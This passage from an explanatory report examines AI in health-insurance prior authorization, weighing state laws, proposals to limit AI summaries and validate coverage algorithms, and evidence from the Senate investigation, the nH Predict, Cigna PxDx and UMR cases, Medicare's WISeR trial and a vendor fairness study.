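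A summary's emphasis matters too. It could open with the missing therapy or with the instability on the scan, and might be accurate either way. Mello points out that outsiders can't see how insurers prompt their models, so an insurer could steer a model toward summaries that make requests look weak. She describes this as a risk and offers no evidence that an insurer has done it. Euan Ashley, the Stanford cardiologist who interviewed her, added that people read polished text quickly and tend to assume it is correct.

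*When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, Stanford Health Policy's account of its January 2026 article in the journal Health Affairs, adds that reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives to question a recommendation. Tools that estimate when a patient can leave a rehabilitation hospital also rarely have data on who could help the patient at home, and a physician who reads only the output may not think to ask.

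Mello and colleagues also worry that errors could build up. If staff accept a wrong output, a model that learns from accepted outputs may repeat the mistake. One regional insurer told the consumer advocates' researchers that it "freezes" each model for one to two years and retrains it separately before using the new version. This stops a model from changing unnoticed, but the new version could still learn from reviewers' mistakes.

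The argument rests mostly on general findings about human judgment. Becker's *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say* quotes the researchers acknowledging that no study has compared denials, or wrongful denials, in reviews with and without AI. Insurers also haven't disclosed how long their reviewers spend on the files they deny.

### A file without a summary

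Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess the more complex ones without an AI-written summary or a recommended denial. In the interview, Mello said more simply that once the software can't approve a request, the insurer should stop using the software and give the reviewer "a fresh file with no curation, no framing." She offered this as an interim measure because insurers have released too little information to support a firmer recommendation.

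Under this rule, the physician would receive the surgeon's whole fax, including the therapy record. The physician might still overlook the record, but would not have read in a summary that it didn't exist. The software would still have some influence, because a physician who sees only the requests it declined to approve knows what it concluded. An insurer could weaken that signal by mixing in some requests that the software would have approved, but this would require more reviews.

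None of the 2026 laws on AI in utilization review appears to meet this standard.

| Law | Closest provision | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama SB 63 | Insurers certify each year how their AI uses data | AI may recommend a decision |
| Colorado HB 1139 | Insurers disclose where in the process they use AI | AI may assist with reviews |
| Georgia SB 444 | Software may not supersede the clinical peer's judgment | Software may take part in decisions |
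| Iowa HF 2635 | The insurer attests to the reviewer's qualifications | AI may carry out the initial review |
| Minnesota HF 4188 | A physician makes the denial | Accounts of the law mention no limit on AI summaries |
| Utah SB 319 | The reviewer exercises independent medical judgment | The reviewer may rely partly on AI |
| Washington SB 5395 | The reviewer considers the patient's history and the provider's recommendation | AI may aid a denial, and insurers report how often it does |

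In the opening declaration of Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), lawmakers warned about AI that would "make or materially influence" denials without meaningful human oversight. The binding text is narrower. It forbids a medical denial based solely on AI output unless a qualified professional reviews and approves it, which is stricter than Georgia's requirement that a peer participate. Insurers must also tell the state at which points they use AI and how people oversee it, and their systems must keep audit logs. Colorado officials could therefore learn that a language model summarizes every file before the physician opens it, but the act wouldn't let them object to the summary itself. Among the earlier laws, Texas's ban on software that "partly" makes a denial may come closer to Mello's standard, depending on how courts read it.

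The laws come closer to meeting some of the group's other recommendations. Mello and colleagues want insurers to monitor each tool after adopting it, check that its training data resemble their own patients, and update it when coverage policies change. Colorado and Washington both require periodic reviews of accuracy. The group would apply the closest scrutiny to tools that could wrongly flag a request as one that can't be approved, and thinks using AI for some complex decisions may have to wait until the technology improves.

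The number of tools makes it difficult to review each one. Mello said UnitedHealthcare has more than a thousand uses of AI. Many of them probably have nothing to do with coverage, but a committee that spent one working day on each would need about four years.

### Testing the software before insurers use it

*An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) reviews Oliva's article *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms in the Shadow of ERISA*, which the Michigan Law Review will publish in 2027. Oliva proposes a model state law, the Algorithm Validation Act, that concerns the software itself. She borrows from the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, because faulty coverage software, like a faulty high-risk device, can endanger a patient's life or health.

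Under such a law, a company would have to validate a tool for judging spinal fusion requests before selling it. A new state Algorithm Policy Office, staffed with data scientists, biostatisticians, health researchers and civil rights lawyers, would run the system. Monitoring would continue after insurers began using the tool, so the office might notice if an unusual share of the fusion denials the tool contributed to were overturned on appeal. The law would also require enough disclosure for patients to contest a denial, and would let private parties sue over violations.

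The duties would fall on the vendor, not the health plan. One vendor may supply a Medicare Advantage plan, an ordinary insurer and a large employer's self-insured plan, and Oliva wants the same standard to apply to all of them. This design is also meant to avoid ERISA, on the theory that a general rule about a product isn't a rule about employee benefits. The NAIC's bulletin reaches vendors less directly. According to KFF, it lets regulators ask insurers about the testing of their vendors' models.

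Oliva concedes that the scope of ERISA is unsettled and that courts could read it broadly enough to block part of the proposal. Even then, she thinks the proposal would cover insured employer plans, church and government plans, Medicaid managed care and Medicare Advantage, leaving out only self-insured employer plans. Including Medicare Advantage is a bold claim. A year earlier, in InsuranceNewsNet's *How artificial intelligence controls your health insurance coverage*, Oliva wrote that states generally can't regulate Medicare. Her newer position seems to depend on courts accepting the distinction between a vendor and a plan.

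In 2025, Oliva looked mainly to the federal government to regulate coverage software. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* describes her argument that the FDA could treat the software as a medical device because it controls access to treatment, or that Congress could amend the law to make that explicit. She now thinks states shouldn't wait for federal action.

To test a tool that reviews requests for spinal fusion, the state would need cases in which it already knows the right answer. The comparison with medical devices doesn't solve this problem. The state can't rely on an insurer's past decisions, because some of them were wrong. A panel of spine surgeons could judge a sample of cases, but surgeons disagree about when fusion is necessary, and the plan's criteria may differ from theirs.

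Insurers also adjust the tools they buy. Two insurers could use the same model with different approval thresholds, or give the same language model different instructions for summarizing a file. A test before sale would miss these choices, so a state would have to rely heavily on monitoring afterwards. If an insurer builds its own model, the state would have to treat the insurer as a vendor, which makes the rule look more like regulation of the plan.

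Monahan, who strongly favors the proposal, writes that proprietary AI, rather than a human reviewer, "often" generates denials. The NAIC's survey doesn't support that, since it found only four such systems in use in the individual market. But the case for validation doesn't depend on that claim, because a faulty tool can lead to a wrong denial even if a physician makes the final decision.

### What consumer advocates ask of regulators

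The NAIC's consumer representatives bring patients' concerns to state regulators but do not work for the association. Their main statement on this subject is NAIC Consumer Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance* (2024), for which researchers at the University of Chicago's NORC reviewed the literature and interviewed seven organizations. With so few interviews, it is better evidence of what people in the field worry about than of how often things go wrong. The representatives asked regulators and lawmakers to:

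- require insurers to disclose how far AI contributed to a decision, for example whether it "substantially" or "minimally" assisted
- have specialists audit the tools regularly on the state's behalf
- settle in advance whether the insurer or the vendor answers for harm
- protect reviewers who overrule the software, and end financial incentives based solely on the number of claims they process
- make a clinically trained case manager available to any patient who appeals a denial that AI recommended
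- consider requiring each insurer to keep a register of what AI does in its review process
- set penalties large enough to influence insurers

The request about incentives addresses a problem that most of the debate over AI overlooks. A physician who loses pay or risks dismissal for working slowly has a reason to click "agree," whatever the law requires of the review. Neither Georgia's SB 444 nor Colorado's HB 1139 removes that incentive.

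The representatives' report gives three examples of AI in utilization review. The mildest, labeled "Administrative-Only," is a program that gathers the relevant facts into a single document for a nurse. The report treats the decision as the nurse's alone, but Mello and colleagues see a danger in this use. They have the better argument, as the missed therapy record shows.

In August, Schmid, Ting and Turner (2026) asked NAIC regulators in *Consumers' Perspective* for tests of AI tools before launch and while in use, access to the criteria that insurers' contractors apply, and a "meaningful human in the loop." To support the last request, they cited ProPublica's report on a Cigna doctor who said her bosses pressed her to review cases too quickly. They also asked for a permanent NAIC working group on prior authorization that would draft a model law.

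Their other main request is for public figures on each plan, including denial rates and the results of appeals. In the federal Marketplace, denial rates ranged from 3 to 25 percent and overturn rates from 16 to 54 percent, so such figures could help people choose a plan. But the proposed measures don't separate decisions that involved AI from the rest. The proposed denial rate also excludes requests with incomplete information. If software missed the therapy record and the insurer classed the request as incomplete, the fusion denial would not be counted.

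### Time, money and expertise

Mello's rule would take more of reviewers' time. If an insurer received 1,000 requests, its software approved 700, and a summary would save a reviewer ten minutes on each of the others, reviewing those 300 files without summaries would take 50 more hours. Reviewers would also handle more than the 15 percent of requests that Mello described as hard calls, because insurers deny roughly that share and reviewers also approve many requests that software can't. Her group accepts that insurers would save less time.

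Lawmakers have meanwhile shortened the deadlines. Washington State gives insurers three calendar days, not counting holidays, to decide a complete standard request that arrives electronically, and one day for an urgent one. An insurer without enough reviewers might rush the unsummarized files, which would defeat the purpose. In Georgia, a request is automatically authorized if the insurer misses the deadline, so the insurer bears most of the risk of delay.

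Ashley raised a more basic objection. In his experience, the insurer's doctor on a peer-to-peer call is very rarely an expert in the condition, while language models can provide detailed knowledge of narrow specialties. Taking AI away might leave the patient with a less informed reviewer. Mello replied that reviewers could consult a tool built for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence, instead of one built for insurers. This is sensible, but it makes the attestation harder to write, because a reviewer could paste the whole file into the clinical tool, ask whether to deny the request, and again rely on an AI summary.

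Oliva's plan could slow approvals in another way. If every coverage tool must be validated before use, patients will have to wait even for tools that only approve requests. Oliva responds to the charge of stifling innovation by saying that if the rules make a "clinically unsound algorithm" uneconomical to sell, "that is a regulatory success." Her response doesn't address the delay to good tools. A state could give approval-only tools a faster validation process, in line with the Mello group's advice to concentrate on tools that might wrongly signal a denial.

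Regulators may also lack the skills to evaluate insurers' algorithms. Colorado passed a law in 2021 that requires insurers to test their algorithms for discrimination. The NAIC Consumer Representatives found that by late 2024 the state's insurance commissioner had adopted detailed requirements only for life insurance, and that the state had limited expertise in evaluating such systems. Oliva proposes a new specialized office, while the representatives would pay outside experts. Small states would struggle to staff their own office, though several could share one. Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, would rather learn more first. He said in InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* that going further now "may be premature," but that he didn't mean legal action was unnecessary.

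Vendors and insurers often treat their models as trade secrets, which Oliva says shields the models from outside review. Secrecy is a reasonable objection to publishing a model's design, but a much weaker one to a confidential examination by the state. Schmid and colleagues cite NAIC guidance, written for a survey of life insurers, that proprietary information used in the business of insurance falls under state authority. Patients rarely need the design. To appeal the fusion denial, the patient needs to know that the insurer found no record of physical therapy, and the insurer can disclose that without revealing how its software works.

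## Whether AI leads to more wrongful denials

Researchers have barely tested whether AI causes insurers to deny care that patients are entitled to, though many supporters of the state laws believe it does. As of January 2026, Mello and her colleagues knew of no study comparing denials with and without AI, according to Becker's.

To run such a study, an insurer could give physicians AI summaries for 1,000 spinal fusion requests and no summaries for another 1,000 similar requests. Independent surgeons would judge every denial against the plan's criteria. Suppose physicians denied 180 of the requests with summaries, 25 of them wrongly, and 140 of those without, 30 of them wrongly. AI would have led to more denials but fewer wrongful ones. The existing evidence consists mostly of counts of denials or appeals, so it can't distinguish this result from the increase in wrongful denials that critics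 fear.

AI could plausibly raise or lower the number of wrongful denials. Mello and colleagues expect fewer if software helps doctors' offices send complete and well-explained requests. They also worry that cheaper reviews could make a flawed process worse, for instance if insurers used the savings to review more care. If an insurer has rarely reversed its denials, a tool that predicts whether an appeal will succeed may recommend against appealing, which rewards the insurer for denying care.

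### The Senate investigation

The most detailed evidence comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. These companies covered nearly 60 percent of people in Medicare Advantage. The report focuses on post-acute care, which patients receive in skilled nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals after leaving an ordinary hospital.

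The table shows the share of requests for skilled nursing facilities that each insurer initially denied. The last column covers all three kinds of facility, and its figures for Humana and CVS are calculated from the report's data.

| Insurer | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | All post-acute care, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% | 22.7% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% | about 25% |
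| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% | about 26% |

UnitedHealthcare's figures are the most suggestive of an effect from AI. Its denial rate for skilled nursing rose ninefold in three years. In March 2021, an internal committee announced that the company would move post-acute care for its Medicare Advantage patients to naviHealth, a sister company. NaviHealth's first full year managing that care was 2022. Its algorithm, nH Predict, forecasts how much care a patient will need.

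The rate had nearly tripled by 2020, before the move, so the timing fits only partly. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare still denied a smaller share of skilled nursing requests than CVS, and its denial rate for all post-acute care was close to its competitors'. The company may have begun to refuse necessary care, or stopped approving stays that the others were already refusing. The subcommittee found no sign that patients' need for this care had fallen, but it did not re-examine individual denials to see which were wrong.

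One set of internal UnitedHealthcare minutes comes closer to a comparison with and without AI. In early 2021, the company tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those it set aside for staff. The test produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate." The company attributed the increase to evidence for denial that the original reviewers had missed. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the minutes indicate that clinicians still made the decisions to deny, but did so more often when they used the technology.

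This is fairly direct evidence that software can lead to more denials without issuing any itself. But the subcommittee doesn't say how large the increase was. If the company's explanation is right, the extra denials were correct under its criteria. The company had a financial interest in that explanation, and the report mentions no outside check of the cases.

The report's data imply that CVS's denials of post-acute care rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 61,000 in 2022, or 70 percent, though its denial rate changed only slightly. Requests for this care grew by 57.5 percent over that period, while enrollment grew by roughly 40 percent. An insurer can therefore deny far more care by requiring authorization more often, and automation makes that cheaper. In January 2019, CVS expected 16 percent more requests for surgeries and other procedures in its Medicare division that year, but planned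 for 9 percent fewer clinical staff to review them. The link to AI is weaker for post-acute care, because CVS told the subcommittee that it did not use its predictive models to decide on admissions to facilities in those years.

CVS tested one such model on nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests at two settings. At the setting meant to maximize automatic approvals, the model approved 2.1 percent of requests that staff thought CVS should deny, which the company counted as mistakes, and CVS would have lost more than $400,000 overall. At the setting meant to maximize savings, these mistakes fell to 1.5 percent, and CVS would have saved about $3.6 million. The calculation, as the subcommittee describes it, didn't include any cost for wrongly denying care. A stricter setting makes more patients wait for a reviewer, though it doesn't itself deny anything, since reviewers can still approve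 the requests the model leaves to them.

CVS also had much more to gain financially from denials than from automating approvals. In 2022, it estimated that automatically approving inpatient admissions could save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs across all its business. It valued its denials of such admissions at $2.5 billion.

Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9 percent in 2020 to 61.4 percent in 2022, but the subcommittee could not determine how much Humana used predictive technology to deny requests. The increase followed training sessions that stressed the high cost of these hospitals. Part of it was probably a return to normal, because the rate had been 57.3 percent in 2019, before Humana relaxed some requirements during the pandemic.

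### Where "16 times" comes from

Readers often take a statistic from the Senate report to mean that AI denies care 16 times as often as people do. Lubell, writing for the AMA, cites the subcommittee's figures to support the accusation that some AI tools deny care at up to 16 times the usual rate.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that in 2022, Humana denied requests for post-acute care at more than 16 times its overall denial rate. Neither rate separates decisions that involved AI from those that did not.

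Humana's multiple is so large mainly because its overall denial rate was low. It denied about 25 percent of post-acute requests, which implies an overall rate of about 1.5 percent. UnitedHealthcare denied a similar share of post-acute requests, 22.7 percent, but its overall rate was 7.6 percent, so its multiple was only three.

### The nH Predict lawsuits

Patients' families have sued UnitedHealth and Humana over nH Predict. *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleges that the company used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgment to cut off post-acute care. A similar suit against Humana followed in Kentucky in December 2023.

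The algorithm compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long they will need care. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes a 2019 document that projected 16.6 days for a patient in a skilled nursing facility. According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. The close match suggests that the forecast influenced the decision, but this is a single case, and the patient might have been ready to leave by then.

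The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, because more than 90 percent of the denials that patients appeal are reversed, either by the company or by federal administrative law judges. That doesn't show that nine out of ten of all denials are wrong, because only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, according to the complaint. On those numbers, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18, and the other 9,980 would not be reviewed on appeal.

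A 90 percent reversal rate would not be very unusual for Medicare Advantage either. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers reversed more than 80 percent of appealed denials in every year from 2019 to 2024. One insurer, Centene, reversed 95.5 percent in 2024. To show that nH Predict makes mistakes more often than people do, the plaintiffs would need a comparison with similar denials made without it.

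UnitedHealth says nH Predict serves as a guide to the care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions, which the company says follow Medicare's coverage criteria. It told the Senate investigators that the tool did not decide whether to admit patients to facilities. An internal presentation from 2022 described staff using it "to determine optimal" placement, but the company called that document mistaken.

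In February 2025, the judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law preempts them, but allowed claims for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. The contract claim rests on UnitedHealth's promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win by proving that the company broke that promise, even if the court never determines how often the algorithm was wrong.

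### Most denials are never tested

Appeals are the most common source of figures on wrongful denials, but they cover a small and unrepresentative share of cases. The table compares prior authorization requests in Medicare Advantage with claims for care already received under HealthCare.gov plans, which states regulate. The HealthCare.gov figures come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026).

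| 2024 | Medicare Advantage requests | HealthCare.gov in-network claims |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 52.8 million | 451 million |
| Denied | 4.1 million (7.7%) | 85 million (19%) |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.5% | about 0.3% |
| Share of appeals that reversed the denial | 80.7% | 34% |

Suppose patients appeal 12 percent of 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials, and insurers reverse 80 percent of the denials appealed. Then 96 denials are reversed, 24 are upheld, and 880 are never appealed. If every appeal was decided correctly, the number of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 96, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 976, if all of them were wrong.

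Even the 96 are uncertain, since plans reverse some denials only because a missing record arrived later. Medicare Advantage plans also have a particular reason to reverse denials, because an outside reviewer automatically examines every denial they uphold. According to KFF, the federal inspector general has suggested that this may explain why they reverse more denials than Medicaid and Marketplace plans do. In training material that the Senate investigators obtained, Humana warned staff that reversals by the outside reviewer affected the company's public star rating.

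A company could also lower its reversal rate without making fewer mistakes. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal, so the company could make the "correct decision" earlier. If the company took more care only with those cases, fewer appeals would succeed, but patients unlikely to appeal would not benefit.

The health department's inspector general has used a better method, which doesn't depend on who appeals. The office examined a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from 2019 and found that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The estimate predates today's language models, and the subcommittee reports no separate rate for denials that involved AI. An auditor could repeat the review and compare denials that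 involved AI with those that didn't.

National denial rates have not risen steadily as insurers adopted AI. KFF reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.4 percent of requests in 2022, 6.4 percent in 2023 and 7.7 percent in 2024. The denial rate for HealthCare.gov claims has also stayed about the same. These rates are evidence against a large general increase in denials, but not against more mistakes in particular types of care. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled, while its overall rate rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent.

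The 2025 Medicare Advantage figures given earlier, a 12 percent denial rate and a 67 percent overturn rate, do not establish a change from 2024. They cover only standard requests at the largest insurers, and KFF weighted them by enrollment.

Denial rates also differ widely between insurers for the same kind of care. In June 2024, 19 Medicare Advantage organizations denied 12 percent of skilled nursing requests, with individual insurers' rates ranging from 0.4 to 23 percent, according to a June 2026 inspector general's report described in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026). Differences in patients, providers and paperwork may explain part of this gap. Regulators could ask whether the insurers with the highest denial rates use different software from those with the lowest, which the published rates don't show.

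The figures for HealthCare.gov plans are even less useful for judging AI. Most state laws on AI apply only to decisions about medical necessity. According to KFF, medical necessity made up only 5 percent of the reasons insurers gave for denying in-network claims, while 25 percent were administrative and 36 percent were "other." A rise or fall in total claim denials could therefore have little to do with the decisions these laws regulate.

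Surveys suggest that patients appeal far more often than these figures imply. The Commonwealth Fund (2026) found that about half of people who experienced a denial appealed it. The survey counts people, who may remember a refused operation better than a rejected laboratory bill, while the HealthCare.gov data count every claim. Among those who appealed a prior authorization denial, 30 percent obtained the recommended care and another 25 percent obtained an alternative. An alternative might not count as a full success, for example when a patient asks for a spinal fusion and receives coverage only for injections.

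### Outside reviewers are reversing more denials in New York

Decisions by independent reviewers are better evidence of mistakes than insurers' own reversals, because the reviewers don't work for the insurers. A study of New York's external appeals, published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026, found that reviewers overturned 38 percent of the denials they reviewed in 2019 and 52.5 percent in 2025. Appeals rose from 4,128 to 9,805 over the same period, according to Clark (2026). Successful appeals therefore more than tripled, from about 1,600 to about 5,100 a year.

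If patients had just begun to appeal weaker cases, the success rate would probably have fallen. The increase could reflect more mistakes by insurers, possibly through their use of AI. It could also reflect better appeals, since doctors and patients can now use AI to find evidence and draft letters. Healthcare Dive lists human error, outdated clinical criteria and inappropriate conduct by insurers among the possible reasons for the denials. The reported results don't separate denials that involved AI from those that didn't.

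A second study found a similar reversal rate. *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*, published by Becker's, reports that researchers at the University of California San Francisco examined 51,236 reviews from 2019 to 2023 in California, New York, Oregon and Washington. Reviewers overturned 46 percent of the denials. About 65 percent of the cases (33,259) came from New York, so the two studies overlap heavily and their results are not independent.

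Patients who seek external review are also an unusual group. KFF found that HealthCare.gov enrollees sought external review of only about 4 percent of the denials that insurers upheld on internal appeal, among insurers with enough cases to report. People who persist this long may have stronger cases or more help than those who give up, so the 46 percent figure cannot be applied to all denials.

### Medicare's six-state trial

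On 1 January 2026, the federal government began a trial of AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private vendors review requests for services that the government considers vulnerable to fraud or waste, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds, nerve stimulator implants and some orthopedic pain treatments. The government postponed review of two other services, which account for less than 1 percent of spending on the services in the trial, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*.

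The digital rights group EFF obtained government records showing that two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a plan to correct its performance. For comparison, KFF found that traditional Medicare denied 22.9 percent of prior authorization requests in fiscal year 2024, when prior authorization applied to a different set of services.

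The vendors have a direct financial reason to deny requests. Under CMS's payment rules, a vendor can earn money when it finds that a request does not meet Medicare's coverage criteria. The payment depends partly on what Medicare usually spends on the service, so a vendor generally earns more by refusing an expensive implant than a cheap injection. A vendor doesn't earn the payment if the provider resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal, but this safeguard helps only when someone challenges the denial. The vendors' pay also depends on quality scores, though EFF reports that low scores reduce it by only 5 to 10 percent.

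WISeR cannot isolate the effect of AI because it introduced AI, new authorization requirements and payment for denials at the same time. Human reviewers paid the same way might also deny many requests. High denial rates could even be appropriate if the government chose services that doctors often order unnecessarily. CMS could learn much more by randomly assigning requests to reviewers with or without AI and paying both groups the same way.

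The trial's effects on patients are also unclear so far. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from Senator Cantwell's office, describes longer waits for care, based on hospital association data from 16 hospitals in Washington State. The report comes from an opponent of the program and covers only one state. In June, Representative DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS for each state's approvals, denials, dismissals, response times and appeals. Appeal results would help show how many of the 20,000 denials were mistaken, though independent review of a random sample of them would be better.

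### Testing a model against nurses

Researchers can also test a model directly by comparing its recommendations with those of human reviewers. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, did this with 7,166 real requests covering 27 medical guidelines. They work for Anterior, which sells the system. It uses language models to read patients' records and apply an insurer's criteria, then recommends either approving the request or sending it to a person, but never denying it.

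The researchers tested whether the system makes mistakes more often for some groups of patients than for others. They counted an error whenever the system approved a request that a nurse would have sent for further review, or sent on a request that a nurse would have approved. They then compared error rates between two groups, such as women and men, rather than approval rates, because groups can have different medical needs. They considered a difference negligible if its 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely within 5 percentage points of zero.

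Error rates were similar across sexes, age groups and types of insurance, which the researchers used as a rough measure of income. The result for race was inconclusive because too few records stated the patient's race. The researchers could compare only white patients with all others, so a problem affecting one minority group might not have shown up even in a larger sample.

The method could also miss an important kind of bias because it adds the two types of error together. Suppose the system wrongly approves 5 percent of requests from one group and needlessly sends on 1 percent, but wrongly approves 1 percent from another group and needlessly sends on 5 percent. Both groups have an error rate of 6 percent, but patients in the second face unnecessary delays five times as often. The 5-point margin is also generous. If the error rate were 3 percent for one group and 6 percent for another,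 the difference could count as negligible even though one rate is twice the other.

The nurses' decisions were the standard for a correct answer, so the study could not detect mistakes that the nurses and the system shared. If both overlooked physical therapy records in a long faxed file, Selvaraj and colleagues would have counted the system's recommendation as correct. To measure wrongful denials, a study would need to track the requests the system sends to physicians and have independent specialists review the ones the physicians deny.

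## Whether a human reviewer changes the outcome

Nearly all these laws rely on a clinician to catch the software's mistakes. Adding a clinician to check denials that software would otherwise issue alone can only help patients get care, because the clinician either upholds the denial or approves the request. But insurers say clinicians already make their medical denials. If so, the question is whether clinicians decide better or worse with the software's advice than without it.

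### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service, described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis." They relied on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

Cigna made a list of the tests and treatments it would accept for particular diagnoses. When a provider billed for care the patient had already received, a program called PxDx compared the procedure with the diagnosis. If they matched, Cigna could pay automatically. Otherwise, the program marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna. Former employees said these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. As described, PxDx applied fixed rules and did not need machine learning.

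Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that took about 100 hours. Cigna's internal dashboards that year allowed four minutes for a prior authorization request, according to an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that supports single-payer insurance. At that rate, the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours.

Former executives said that the usual review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars per denied claim. Cigna had therefore been paying many small claims without checking them. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. A full review would probably have cost more than that. If the law had required doctors to open every file, Cigna might well have kept paying for the test,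 which would have benefited patients even if no doctor caught a mistake.

A second reviewer doesn't always reverse a denial. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, had a vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though a patient needs a test to document one. An independent reviewer sided with van Terheyden seven months after the test.

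Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and never prevents care, because the review happens after treatment. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, defended it as an inexpensive way to find claims Cigna had a right to deny. But he said PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that."

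### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that about 80 percent of appeals against Cigna's denials succeeded. Cigna had estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

The patients' plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors were the ones using the PxDx algorithm. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. He also doubted that a doctor could oversee the algorithm in 1.2 seconds. On a motion to dismiss, he had to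 accept the patients' allegations as true, so the order does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

The judge applied a California statute that lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. Washington and Iowa now have similar rules, so patients there could cite the order, although it doesn't bind other courts. The order would be less useful in Georgia, where SB 444 requires only that a clinical peer participate in the review.

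Cigna (2025) has since denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm," but admitted using it to decide whether some services were medically necessary. Three of the six original plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter and that these three received none, and they had no evidence to the contrary.

Two plaintiffs remained by August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Both sides proposed to finish arguing in March 2027 over whether the plaintiffs can represent a larger group of patients, and the court had set a trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna faces a similar suit in Connecticut, where it called the news article behind the case "misleading," according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023).

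### UMR's denials without a reviewer

UMR, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, runs self-insured health plans for employers. It serves more than five million people (US Department of Labor, 2023). In its *Complaint* (2023), the department accused UMR of denying two kinds of claims in bulk.

UMR allegedly checked emergency room claims for about 371 plans against a list of diagnosis codes and denied any claim with no code on the list, without considering anything else. Federal law required UMR to consider whether a person with average medical knowledge would have thought the symptoms needed immediate attention. A patient with severe chest pain might meet that test even if the final diagnosis was heartburn.

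The department also alleged that UMR denied every claim for a urine drug test from August 2015 to August 2018, usually telling patients that the test was not medically necessary. UMR then began paying for some tests in emergency settings because it had found that 98 percent of its denials of emergency room tests were overturned on appeal.

UMR decided those appeals itself, so its own review changed the outcome. People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, and the complaint doesn't say how many people appealed. But the first decision had involved no medical judgment, so even a brief look at the claim could improve on it.

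The *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025) from the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin settled the case for at least $20.25 million plus penalties. It bars UMR from using either policy unless the law changes. Patients receive $68.85 for each affected drug test, or up to $172.12 if they can prove they paid more. UMR may charge the payments to the employers' plans it administers, so the plans may bear much of the cost. A judge signed the order on 19 March 2025, according to Law360's *Consent Order Worth More Than $20M Resolves Suit Against TPA* (2025). UMR admitted no wrongdoing, and Mondaq reports that the company disagrees with some of the allegations.

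### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Neither case shows what a careful reviewer does with a wrong recommendation. Researchers have studied this mainly in diagnosis, where they can knowingly give doctors wrong advice and look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it enough.

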